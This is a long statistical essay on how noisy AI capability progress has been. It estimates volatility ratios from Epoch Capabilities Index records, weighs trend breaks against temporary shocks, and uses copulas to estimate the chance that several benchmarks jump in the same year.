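The squared residuals add up to 14.7. Fitting a line to 13 data points leaves 11 degrees of freedom, so the residual variance is 14.7/11 = 1.33 and the standard deviation is about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. The squared standard errors average 1.97, for a typical error of 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.97 from 1.33 gives a negative number, so the estimated variance from real changes is zero. Independent errors of this size would usually produce more scatter than the table contains.

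The models share benchmarks, though, so their errors are not independent. If the index slightly overstates how far apart the hardest benchmarks are, it raises the scores of all recent models together. That changes the slope of the trend but creates hardly any scatter around it. The standard errors mostly grow from GPT-5, an anchor, to Claude Fable 5, as they would if part of the error came from this overstatement. If half the error variance is shared, only the other half, 0.98, should be subtracted. The real residuals then have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or about two weeks of progress.

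This treats deviations from the line as temporary. For a random walk, the forecaster has to use the changes between records instead. The record rose by 25.84 points in 1.74 years, an average of 14.9 points a year. The squares of the deviations in the last column add up to 28.5. Estimating the average uses up one of the twelve changes, so the yearly variance is

*K*² = (28.5 × 12/11) / 1.74 ≈ 17.9

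The volatility *K* is therefore 4.2 points, and the volatility ratio is 4.2/14.9 = 0.28. A typical yearly shock would equal about three and a half months of progress. Giving each change equal weight, after adjusting for the time it took, raises the ratio to 0.31. The difference comes mainly from o3, which gained 2.4 points in 16 days.

Both ratios overstate real volatility because they still include measurement error. Subtracting half of the error leaves a ratio of 0.14, and subtracting all of it leaves nothing. However, with only twelve changes, the 95 percent interval around 0.28 runs from 0.20 to 0.48 before any correction for error, even if the shocks are Gaussian.

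The changes also tend to alternate between above and below their average, much as measurement error would make them. Their deviations from the average switch sign nine times out of a possible eleven, and the correlation between successive deviations is −0.57, with a standard error of about 0.29. In a random walk with measurement error, the average product of successive deviations estimates the negative of the error variance. The resulting estimate of the error is 1.2 points per score, which is close to the published error bars even though the calculation does not use them.

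Real but temporary leads would produce the same pattern. If a company releases an unusually strong model and its competitors need a few months to catch up, a large gain is followed by a small one. Including only record scores in the series has a similar effect, because a model that is far ahead delays the next record. So the alternation is good evidence that most shocks are not permanent, but weaker evidence that they are measurement errors.

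### How far to trust the 0.28

The figure applies only to models that set records, so it hides weak periods, as any running maximum does. Just before OpenAI released o1, the record was more than four points below the trend line. The table has no row for that day, so the shortfall does not count as a residual. By 13 August 2026, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, and the record was 2.0 points below the line.

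Later revisions can change the scores and even the list of records. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so Claude Fable 5 did not hold the record. Its 90 percent interval was also 11 points wide, compared with 6.4 in September, perhaps partly because GPT-5 still had an interval of its own, from 147.3 to 156.3. Some scores have moved further. In an older fit based on 147 models, o3 scored 144.3 at its high setting. That score has since risen by almost three points, equivalent to more than two months of progress, without any change to the model.

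The choice of period affects the result even more. The series starts with o1-mini, just after the trend break, so the arrival of reasoning models does not count as noise. For the ten non-reasoning records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the same calculation gives a volatility ratio of 0.76, mostly because of the record's 0.3-point gain in the year after GPT-4. The scores from that period are so uncertain that subtracting the error again leaves no detectable volatility, so ten records can establish little.

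If the next record came five months after Claude Fable 5 and six points above the trend line, the standard deviation of the residuals would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 points. The volatility ratio would hardly change, at 0.29, because the average rate of progress would rise too. A forecaster can reasonably use 0.28 as an upper estimate for ordinary noise in the current trend, but that figure doesn't measure how often the trend breaks.

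## Whether AI progress has been unusually noisy

Training compute has been about as noisy as the fast-improving technologies of the past, and algorithmic efficiency has probably been noisier. The Epoch Capabilities Index looks much less noisy than either.

| Series | Period | *c* | How far it compares with the historical 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-improving technologies | Mostly before 2010 | 0.76 (0.48–0.99 for single technologies) | The benchmark. It comes from yearly averages, and single dates a year apart would give about 0.93 |
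| Training compute | 2010–2025 | 0.93 | Closest match, with fifteen yearly changes. Removing estimation error could lower it to about 0.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2012–2023 | 0.7–1.8 | Weak match. It rests on a few innovations and on assumptions about when they took effect |
| ECI, reasoning models | Sept 2024 – June 2026 | 0.28 | Weakest match. It covers twelve gains in 21 months and begins just after a trend break. Removing measurement error lowers it to between 0 and 0.14 |

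A ratio of 0.28 would make the index steadier than any of the 51 technologies in the experience-curve study, where the lowest ratio was 0.45. Some of that steadiness is expected, because the index averages many benchmarks and takes the best model from any company, so one developer's bad year hardly affects it. But the series also leaves out the slow year after GPT-4 and the arrival of reasoning models.

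### Starting the series earlier

The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 go back far enough to add these events back to the calculation. The table below shows the results of repeating the random-walk calculation that gave 0.28, using the same scores but four different starting points.

| First model in the series | What it adds | Average gain (points a year) | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
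| o1-mini, September 2024 | | 14.9 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | The jump to o1-mini | 16.5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | The slow year after GPT-4 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | The jump to GPT-4 | 11.7 | 0.55 |

Adding the jump to o1-mini, which raised the record by 6.6 points in twelve weeks, makes no difference because it increases the volatility and the average rate of progress by about the same proportion.

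Nearly all the extra noise comes from the year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus broke GPT-4's record after 352 days, but by only 0.3 points, when the average rate since 2023 would have added 10.8. That shortfall accounts for 71 percent of the squared deviations in the series that starts with GPT-4. The largest upward deviation is o1-mini's, at 4.1 points, or a little over four months of progress. So the 0.64 is mostly evidence that progress can stall. Treating it as evidence for sudden jumps as well requires the strong assumption that the distribution is symmetric.

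The last row is rougher than the others because the September table has no score for the original GPT-3.5. The calculation uses 113.0, the score of a June 2023 version that was probably better than the original. If the score were 105, the bottom of that version's 90 percent interval, the ratio would be 0.60. GPT-4 looks less exceptional than its reputation suggests. A gain of 13 points in a year equals two years of progress at the rate of the non-reasoning models that followed, but slightly less than one year at today's rate.

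Measurement error explains less of the noise in the longer series. Subtracting half of the published error lowers the ratio from 0.64 to about 0.55, and subtracting all of it lowers the ratio to about 0.45. The closest comparison to the cost data uses the record on 14 March of each year. The record rose by 0.3 points in the first year, 16.2 in the second and 15.9 in the third, which gives a ratio of 0.84, though from only three changes.

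So the index's low noise depends mostly on the starting date. Since GPT-4, the index has been about as noisy as a fast-improving technology normally is. Even if the shocks were Gaussian, the 95 percent interval around 0.64 would be 0.47 to 0.97, which includes the historical 0.76.

### One line or two

These calculations treat everything since 2023 as noise around a single trend. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether a single trend is the right description at all. It used four measures of ability:

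- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2

The researchers fitted eight curves to each of them. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line with at most one bend, which the computer placed wherever it fitted best. The other five bend upwards, ranging from a curve that accelerates only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

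A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so the researchers scored the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on the later ones. They then added the next model to the fit, predicted the rest again, and repeated this to the end of the series. They also checked whether the best curve still had the smallest errors when they dropped any one observation.

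The two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark is unusual because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

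There is strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so suddenly. Several of the upward-bending curves, in which progress accelerates gradually with no jump in 2024, predicted almost as well as the two lines. The two lines also had some help from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew which models would turn out to matter when it divided the data. Nobody making a forecast in June 2024 would have known to draw a second line.

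The label "reasoning" covers two changes that developers made within the same few months. They began to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and the three measures that sped up mostly cover those fields. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved more steadily.

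### A shock or a trend break

The gains of o1-mini and o1 in 2024 count as noise if one trend line is fitted, because they are then two large shocks in a row that raise the estimated volatility. If two lines are fitted, the gains belong to the new trend and leave almost no residual.

On Epoch AI's two lines, the change in September 2024 was a step of 4.7 points and a rise in speed from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year. The step alone was worth about nine months of progress at the old rate. With the faster growth, the lead over the old line reached 12.5 points after one year and 20 points after two, or almost two years and just over three years of progress at the old rate. A trend break can therefore produce a three-year lead even though no model up to Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by much more than one year's progress at that rate.

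A permanent shock would have kept AI a fixed distance ahead of the old trend line, whereas after a break in the trend that distance keeps growing. Forecasts based on the two descriptions therefore differ most for someone planning several years ahead.

They also give very different odds of a three-year jump within one year:

| Description of the past | *c* | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | What it leaves out |
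|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line since GPT-4 | 0.64 | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in 510 | Lasting changes in speed |
| Two lines | 0.28 | Practically zero | 1 in 5,900 | The chance of another break |

To turn the second row into a forecast, the forecaster must add the chance of another break. A break with the same proportions as the last one would produce a jump of about two years in its first year. A three-year jump would require the rate of progress to more than triple. If breaks come once a decade and one in ten is that large, the yearly chance of such a break is 1 percent, which is higher than any figure in the table.

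But the data hardly constrain how often breaks occur. One break in the 3.2 years since GPT-4 is compatible with anything from one every 130 years to 1.7 a year. With two lines, nearly all of the probability therefore comes from the break rate, which cannot be estimated from the residuals. The single line avoids this problem only by assuming that breaks are ordinary shocks.

A forecaster can defend either description but should not mix them. The 0.64 already includes the events of 2024, so a forecaster who uses it and then adds a separate probability for breaks counts those events twice.

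### The case for levelling off

Ordinary noise could also hide a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's time horizons fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, at least as well as an exponential one. The paper fitted the S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in the data.

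They also propose a reason. In their second model, a time horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows an S-curve over time, and the γs are constants. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves with staggered inflection points grows almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. On this view, reasoning became the main source of progress just as larger models and more data stopped producing gains, and exponential growth will end unless there is another breakthrough. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

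The statistical support is thin, as the researchers largely acknowledge. The simple S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but that comparison uses the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. On the raw scale, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10 percent counts 64 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by a factor of two, so a handful of recent models determine the result. How a curve is fitted can also matter more than its shape. A two-part exponential has an error of 2,875, although with γ₂ close to zero it could have reproduced METR's curve and its error of 340. All these errors are also measured on the same data that the researchers used to fit the curves.

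Later models have exceeded the simple S-curve, which has its inflection point in June 2025. Such a curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so horizons could at most have doubled after that date. METR's estimates more than doubled just between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, estimates GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or more, an increase of about eight doublings in three years, with no sign of a ceiling.

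The two-part model is harder to reject, because its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026. The record on Epoch AI's index has since risen by roughly ten points, which corresponds to about two doublings of the time horizon. The model allowed for little more than one doubling, unless a new advance followed reasoning.

Even if the model's dates are wrong, the idea behind it matters for estimating the odds of a jump. If a steady trend is made up of a series of separate technologies, its noise is low because each one happened to arrive as the last was fading. We can learn little from that record about what happens when two arrive together, or when none does.

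### Claude Mythos Preview

Two models released since these trends began can be used to test whether the noise has stayed low. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 but was about six months of progress ahead of it, which put it four months ahead of trend. With a volatility ratio of 0.28, a typical shock over two months is about six weeks of progress, so this jump was 2.9 standard deviations. With the historical ratio of 0.76, a typical shock is almost four months, so the jump was only about one standard deviation.

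The 0.28 describes the whole field, though, and we should expect a single company's models to progress less evenly. Todd reports an outside estimate that puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale. The September trend line was at 159.5 when Anthropic announced the model, so the model was about five weeks ahead, or 1.3 times the usual residual. Todd was told that Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which inflates the highest scores, so the true lead is probably slightly smaller.

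Todd considers a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. A developer can't make its models five times larger every two months, so a gain from this source would bring forward later progress and then fade.

Later releases fit that explanation. Opus 4.7 was back on the company's old trend line. Todd had proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend on Epoch AI's index. The next two records, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were less than two points above it, and by mid-August the record was below it. An estimate that treated Mythos Preview as a permanent shock, or as the start of a faster trend, would have been too high for the following months.

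### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line reaches 167.9 on that date, so the model was 6.1 points above the trend. That gap equals about five months of progress and is 5.3 times the standard deviation of the residuals.

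If the residuals were Gaussian and the line exactly right, a score as high as 174 would have a chance of about 1 in 16 million. But the 90 percent interval that Epoch AI had published for the next record-setting model runs from 164.4 to 173.9 on 9 November. That puts 174 close to the 95th percentile and gives a score that high a chance of about 1 in 20.

Epoch AI calculates the interval from the 500 bootstrap samples behind the index's error bars, fitting a new trend line to each. The chance that the next model scores no more than *x* at date *t* is the average over all the samples:

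*F*(*x* | *t*) = (1/*D*) Σ *F*ᵥ[(*x* − *a* − *bt*) / *s*]

Here *D* is the number of samples. Each sample has its own intercept *a*, slope *b* and residual standard deviation *s*, and *F*ᵥ is the cumulative Student t distribution with that sample's degrees of freedom, *v*. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution.

| Method | Chance of 174 or more on 9 November |
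|---|---|
| September line, Gaussian residuals | 1 in 16 million |
| Same line, allowing for a fit to only 13 models | 1 in 1,700 |
| Random walk from Claude Fable 5, *c* = 0.28 | 1 in 37 |
| Epoch AI's interval | About 1 in 20 |

The second row includes the standard correction for extrapolating a line five months beyond its last point, but it treats the 13 scores as exact. Epoch AI's method also allows for errors the scores share, which can change the line's slope. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, but the top of its interval is 165.8. A line from GPT-5, which is fixed at 150, through that higher score would reach 173.6 by 9 November, which would put Fable 5.2 almost exactly on trend.

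The residuals hardly reflect such errors, so forecasters should not rely on the residual standard deviation alone to predict a new model's score. The random walk gives odds similar to Epoch AI's, but it does so because its shocks add up over the five months since Claude Fable 5.

Epoch AI's interval also applies to one model at one date. Fable 5.2 set at least the second new record after Claude Fable 5, and the chance that at least one of several attempts would exceed the 95th percentile was higher than 5 percent.

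The comparison is also weaker because the line and the score probably come from different versions of the index. The line uses data from 1 September. Bogaart and colleagues announced the new record together with a change to Bayesian scoring, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. They do not say which method produced the score of 174.

Scores had already been drifting upwards before that announcement. In the September table, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1 points. Lee gives it 162 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, with 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, although neither model had improved in the meantime.

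If the same drift added three points to Fable 5.2's score, the model would have scored 171 on the September version. That would be 3.1 points above the line, or less than three months ahead, and well inside the interval. Its five-point lead over Astra, about four months of progress, is a more reliable figure because both scores appear in the same announcement. Bogaart and colleagues also state that Fable 5.2 is above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, so it is more certain that the model was above that trend than how far above it was.

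One model can't show whether Fable 5.2's score was a temporary shock or another break in the trend, and adding it to the record hardly changes the volatility ratio. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the high score is not limited to one company. METR also found signs of faster progress at Anthropic that month. If the next few records continue along the September line, Fable 5.2 had a temporary lead of a few months, as Mythos Preview did. If they stay above that line and the distance grows, forecasters will need a third trend line, and the estimated rate of trend breaks will double.

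## The probability that many abilities jump together

A jump on one benchmark and a jump across most AI abilities are different events. A training method that suits programming can put coding scores two years ahead of their trend and leave other scores unchanged. People who defend computer networks may care only about a jump on one benchmark, but a government planning for job losses in many occupations needs the probability of a jump across most abilities.

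Suppose each of five measures has a 1 percent chance per year of a two-year jump. If the measures were independent, we could multiply these chances, and the probability that all five jump in the same year would be 1 in 10 billion. But AI measures are not independent. When a developer releases a much larger model, its scores in mathematics, programming and science can all rise on the same day for the same reason. If the five measures always moved together, the probability would be 1 percent. The actual probability is somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of 100 million.

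### How closely benchmark scores agree

Researchers usually study the link between abilities with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 open models. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three explained about 97 percent.

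Newer models give similar results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. The first component explained 79.4 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used related methods. The former reported 75 percent for 156 models, and the latter almost 70 percent.

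These shares depend partly on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

share = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

Zhu's 79.4 percent therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, close to the average rank correlation of 0.79 in the same data. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection.

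Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports the lowest share, with the first component capturing about half of the variation. Models that score high on a weaker second component are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, while low-scoring models have the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models have the five highest scores on this component, hence the title.

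Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds produce nearly the same benchmark data, but a breakthrough would lift every score in the deep world and might lift only one in the contingent world. Epoch AI considers the second component a bit of evidence for the contingent world.

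### From levels to shocks

The correlations above compare the levels that models have reached, but a jump is a shock to the trend. Two benchmarks can have highly correlated levels and unrelated shocks. Suppose both rise steadily for ten years, with independent yearly deviations from the trend that are typically worth one year of progress. Because both rise over time, their levels have a correlation of about 0.89, even though their shocks have a correlation of zero.

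Correlations between benchmarks are closer to what the estimate needs once the time trend is removed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line to scores by release date on each of five benchmarks and compared the residuals of 19 models. The average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.47, for school arithmetic and graduate-level science questions, to 0.90, for school arithmetic and programming. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the 95 percent interval for that drop includes zero.

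Even Krakauer's 0.71 is a correlation between the residuals of individual models, not between shocks to the frontier. A small model scores below the trend on every benchmark, and a large one released the same week scores above it, so the residuals agree even if the best available models always score as expected. Model size affects correlations in other data too. According to Zhu, when Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adjusted scores for model scale, the average correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.48.

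The right calculation uses the record on each measure:

1. Put both measures on scales where their trends are straight.
2. Calculate each gain in the record over the same periods.
3. Subtract the gain that the average rate predicts.
4. Correlate what remains.

Epoch AI has published scores on two mathematics tests that can serve as a small example. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of a school competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems. On five dates between September 2024 and August 2025, OpenAI models raised the record on both tests. The last two columns show each gain minus the gain expected at the average rate, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers).

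| Record set by | Date | Mock AIME | FrontierMath | Extra gain, Mock AIME | Extra gain, FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 47% | 2% | | |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 73% | 9% | +0.40 | +0.73 |
| o3-mini | Jan 2025 | 77% | 11% | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 84% | 19% | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 91% | 27% | −0.18 | −0.54 |

The extra gains have a correlation of 0.96, but there are only four of them, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.1 to almost 1. Without the step from o1-mini to o1, the correlation is 0.27. Both tests cover mathematics, so they provide little evidence about whether abilities as different as mathematics and writing jump together.

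Longer series would make the estimated correlation more precise, but slowly. The reasoning models' successive records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) give twelve changes. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.8 has an interval of 0.42 to 0.94. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side takes around 50 independent changes. With yearly data, the current trend on the index provides only two changes, and a correlation calculated from two changes is always 1 or −1.

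Measurement error can bias the estimate in either direction. Independent errors lower the measured correlation between series. If they make up half the variance of each series, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Shared errors can make series look correlated even when the underlying abilities are not. If changes in the tests helped to bend both the ECI and METR's time horizon upwards in 2024, as Lewis suspects, their agreement does not independently confirm a jump.

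A reasonable working range for the correlation between shocks to broad benchmarks is perhaps 0.5 to 0.8, though the evidence is indirect. The correlation could easily be lower for two very different skills.

### Two measures with a 1 percent chance each

If two measures each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a two-year jump and are independent, the chance that both jump in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If their shocks are linked, the forecaster needs a copula, a function that describes how variables move together separately from how each behaves alone. The forecaster can then change the link between the measures without changing the tail of either one or its 1 percent chance of a jump.

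With a Gaussian copula, the forecaster converts each measure's shock to a standard Gaussian scale, on which the 1 percent threshold is *h* = 2.33. For a correlation of ρ, the joint chance is

*P*(both) = ∫ φ(*x*) × *Q*[(*h* − ρ*x*)/√(1 − ρ²)] d*x*, for *x* from *h* to infinity

Here φ is the Gaussian density and *Q* is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds a given value. For ρ = 0.8 the result is 0.38 percent, or 1 in 265, which is 38 times the chance for independent measures.

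The Student t copula takes the link between the measures from a joint Student t distribution. With 3 degrees of freedom, the 1 percent threshold is 4.54, and the same correlation gives a 0.56 percent chance, or 1 in 180, that both measures jump in the same year. The choice of copula matters little for a jump with a 1 percent chance, but much more for rarer jumps. The table shows the chance that the second measure jumps in a year when the first does.

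| Yearly chance for each measure | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.8 | Student t, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 38% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 19% | 54% |

The limit that each column approaches as jumps become ever rarer is the tail dependence, λ. For the Gaussian it is zero at any correlation below 1. For the Student t copula, which Demarta and McNeil (2005) study in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, it is

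λ = 2 × *P*[*T* > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))]

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom and *T* follows a Student t distribution with ν + 1 of them. With ν = 3 and ρ = 0.8, the square root is 0.667, *T* exceeds it with a chance of 27 percent, and λ is 0.54. However extreme a jump in one measure is, the other then has at least an even chance of an equally rare jump.

A derivation on the website Androma explains the difference. If the first shock has size *x*, the second is centred on ρ*x*, so it falls short of *x* by (1 − ρ)*x* on average. Under the Gaussian, the spread around that centre is fixed, so for a large enough *x* the shortfall is many times the spread. Under the Student t, the spread grows with *x*, so the second shock can still reach *x*.

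Student t shocks arise when a single random factor multiplies every measure's Gaussian shock in a given year. The factor is modest in most years, but in a turbulent year it is large and all the measures move more than usual. For AI, a turbulent year could be one when developers adopt a new way of training. Because the factor is shared, the Student t copula links extreme events even at zero correlation, where λ is 0.12 for 3 degrees of freedom. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* (2002) states that there is no general relation between ordinary correlation and dependence in the extremes, so a forecaster who knew the correlation of shocks exactly would still have to choose a copula.

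We won't have enough data to settle that choice soon. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* (2001) found that a Student t copula with many degrees of freedom and a moderate correlation can be hard to tell from a Gaussian one. Even with only 3 degrees of freedom, as here, reliably distinguishing 38 from 56 percent would take about 60 jumps in the first measure, or about 6,000 years if the chance of a jump is 1 percent a year.

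When a jump in a given measure has a 1 percent chance, uncertainty about the correlation affects the joint chance more than the choice of copula does. At ρ = 0.5, the joint chance is 0.13 percent with the Gaussian copula and 0.33 percent with the Student t. Over the working range of correlations, a joint jump is between an eighth and a little over half as likely as a jump in the given measure.

### At least *k* of *n* measures

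Few planners need every measure to jump, or exactly two. A more useful event is a jump in at least *k* out of *n* measures, for example three out of five. If all pairs have the same correlation, each shock can be split into a common part *z*, which is the same for every measure that year, and a part of its own. Once *z* is known, the measures are independent, and under a Gaussian copula each one jumps with the chance

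*p*(*z*) = *Q*[(*h* − √ρ × *z*)/√(1 − ρ)]

The forecaster calculates the binomial chance of at least *k* jumps for each value of *z* and averages over all values:

*P*(at least *k*) = ∫ φ(*z*) × Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*(*z*)ʲ [1 − *p*(*z*)]ⁿ⁻ʲ d*z*

The sum runs over *j* from *k* to *n*, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* measures out of *n*. With a 1 percent threshold and ρ = 0.8, *p*(*z*) is about 1 in 10 million in a year when the common shock is zero. It reaches one half when the common shock is 2.6 standard deviations, and a shock at least that large happens about once in 215 years. For the Student t copula, the forecaster also averages over the shared factor.

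| Measures that jump in the same year | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.8 | Student t, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.60% | 0.81% |
| All 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.12% | 0.28% |

Correlation makes a jump in at least one measure less likely, because the average number of jumps stays at 0.05 a year but more of them fall in the same years. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that at least one measure jumps and greatly understates the chance that many jump together.

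Treating the correlations as equal is a simplification. If three of the five measures test mathematics and programming and the other two test something unrelated, a jump in "at least three" mostly means a jump in mathematics and programming. The forecaster should choose measures that differ in the ways that matter for the decision, or the count will make a narrow jump look broad.

### Uneven gains in Claude Mythos Preview

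Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not improve equally across all abilities, and its gains differed even within computer security. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of trend on its cybersecurity index, which mostly measures how well models write exploits, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. On the general index, an outside estimate reported by Todd put it only about five weeks ahead. Most of the lead in writing exploits was therefore specific to that skill or to closely related ones.

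The evidence is less clear for finding flaws in software, the first half of an attack. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search also rose, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned.

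An unclear gain may still be large. The best models had already nearly solved every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so a jump in that ability could have gone unmeasured. On the other hand, the model raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors and judged the severity of flaws better, which makes each discovery easier to act on.

The British government's AI Security Institute also found uneven progress in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). It reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. The tests may explain part of this contrast, since steady progress on single steps can look sudden on long tasks.

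One model isn't enough to estimate a correlation, and people looked closely at its hacking skills because they already seemed exceptional. Still, the case is evidence against a correlation near 1 for narrow skills.

### Whether compute and efficiency jump together

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency affect nearly every benchmark, so a joint jump in both is a likely source of a broad one. Ruan and colleagues describe a model's abilities as

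ability = θ × log(compute) + ν

where θ and ν depend on the model family and reflect how well its developers turn compute into ability. (This ν has nothing to do with degrees of freedom.) Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A sudden increase in compute should therefore raise many scores together, and by more in a family with a larger θ.

On a log scale, compute and efficiency add up to effective compute, whose volatility depends on the correlation between their shocks:

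*K*² = *K*₁² + *K*₂² + 2ρ*K*₁*K*₂

The year-end record for compute has a drift of 0.66 powers of ten a year and a volatility of 0.62. If efficiency triples every year and has a volatility ratio of 1.3, its drift is 0.48 and its volatility is also 0.62. The table combines compute and efficiency, using Gaussian shocks.

| Correlation of the shocks | *c* for effective compute | Three-year jump in one year |
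|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0 | 0.77 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 in 1,300 |

There seems to be no published estimate of this correlation. The main reason to expect a positive one is that researchers need compute to find new methods and test them at scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for instance, grows with the size of the training run. A promising method also gives a company a reason to spend more on training.

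Within a single year, though, a developer that devotes most of its chips to one enormous training run has fewer left for the experiments that improve efficiency. Discoveries also take time to reach a finished model, so a surge in compute one year may raise efficiency the next year or later. Compute and efficiency would therefore be more strongly linked over three years than over one.

Researchers usually estimate efficiency as the part of a model's ability that compute does not explain, so if they overestimate the compute behind a strong model, they underestimate its efficiency by a similar amount. These errors create a negative correlation between estimated compute and estimated efficiency, even if the real shocks to the two are unrelated. Recent data are especially prone to this because developers have not disclosed compute for most frontier models since mid-2025.

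Outsiders cannot tell how much of Mythos Preview's gain came from its size and how much from better methods, because they have no figures for its training compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026) that the model was not a break in the trend if one accounts for developers' renewed ability to build larger models, although he sees that ability as effectively a break of its own.

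For a one-year window, a correlation between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable, but only for jumps that the supply of chips allows. That supply limits a jump to two or three extra years of compute, so the rest of any larger jump in effective compute has to come from efficiency, whatever the correlation.

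## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

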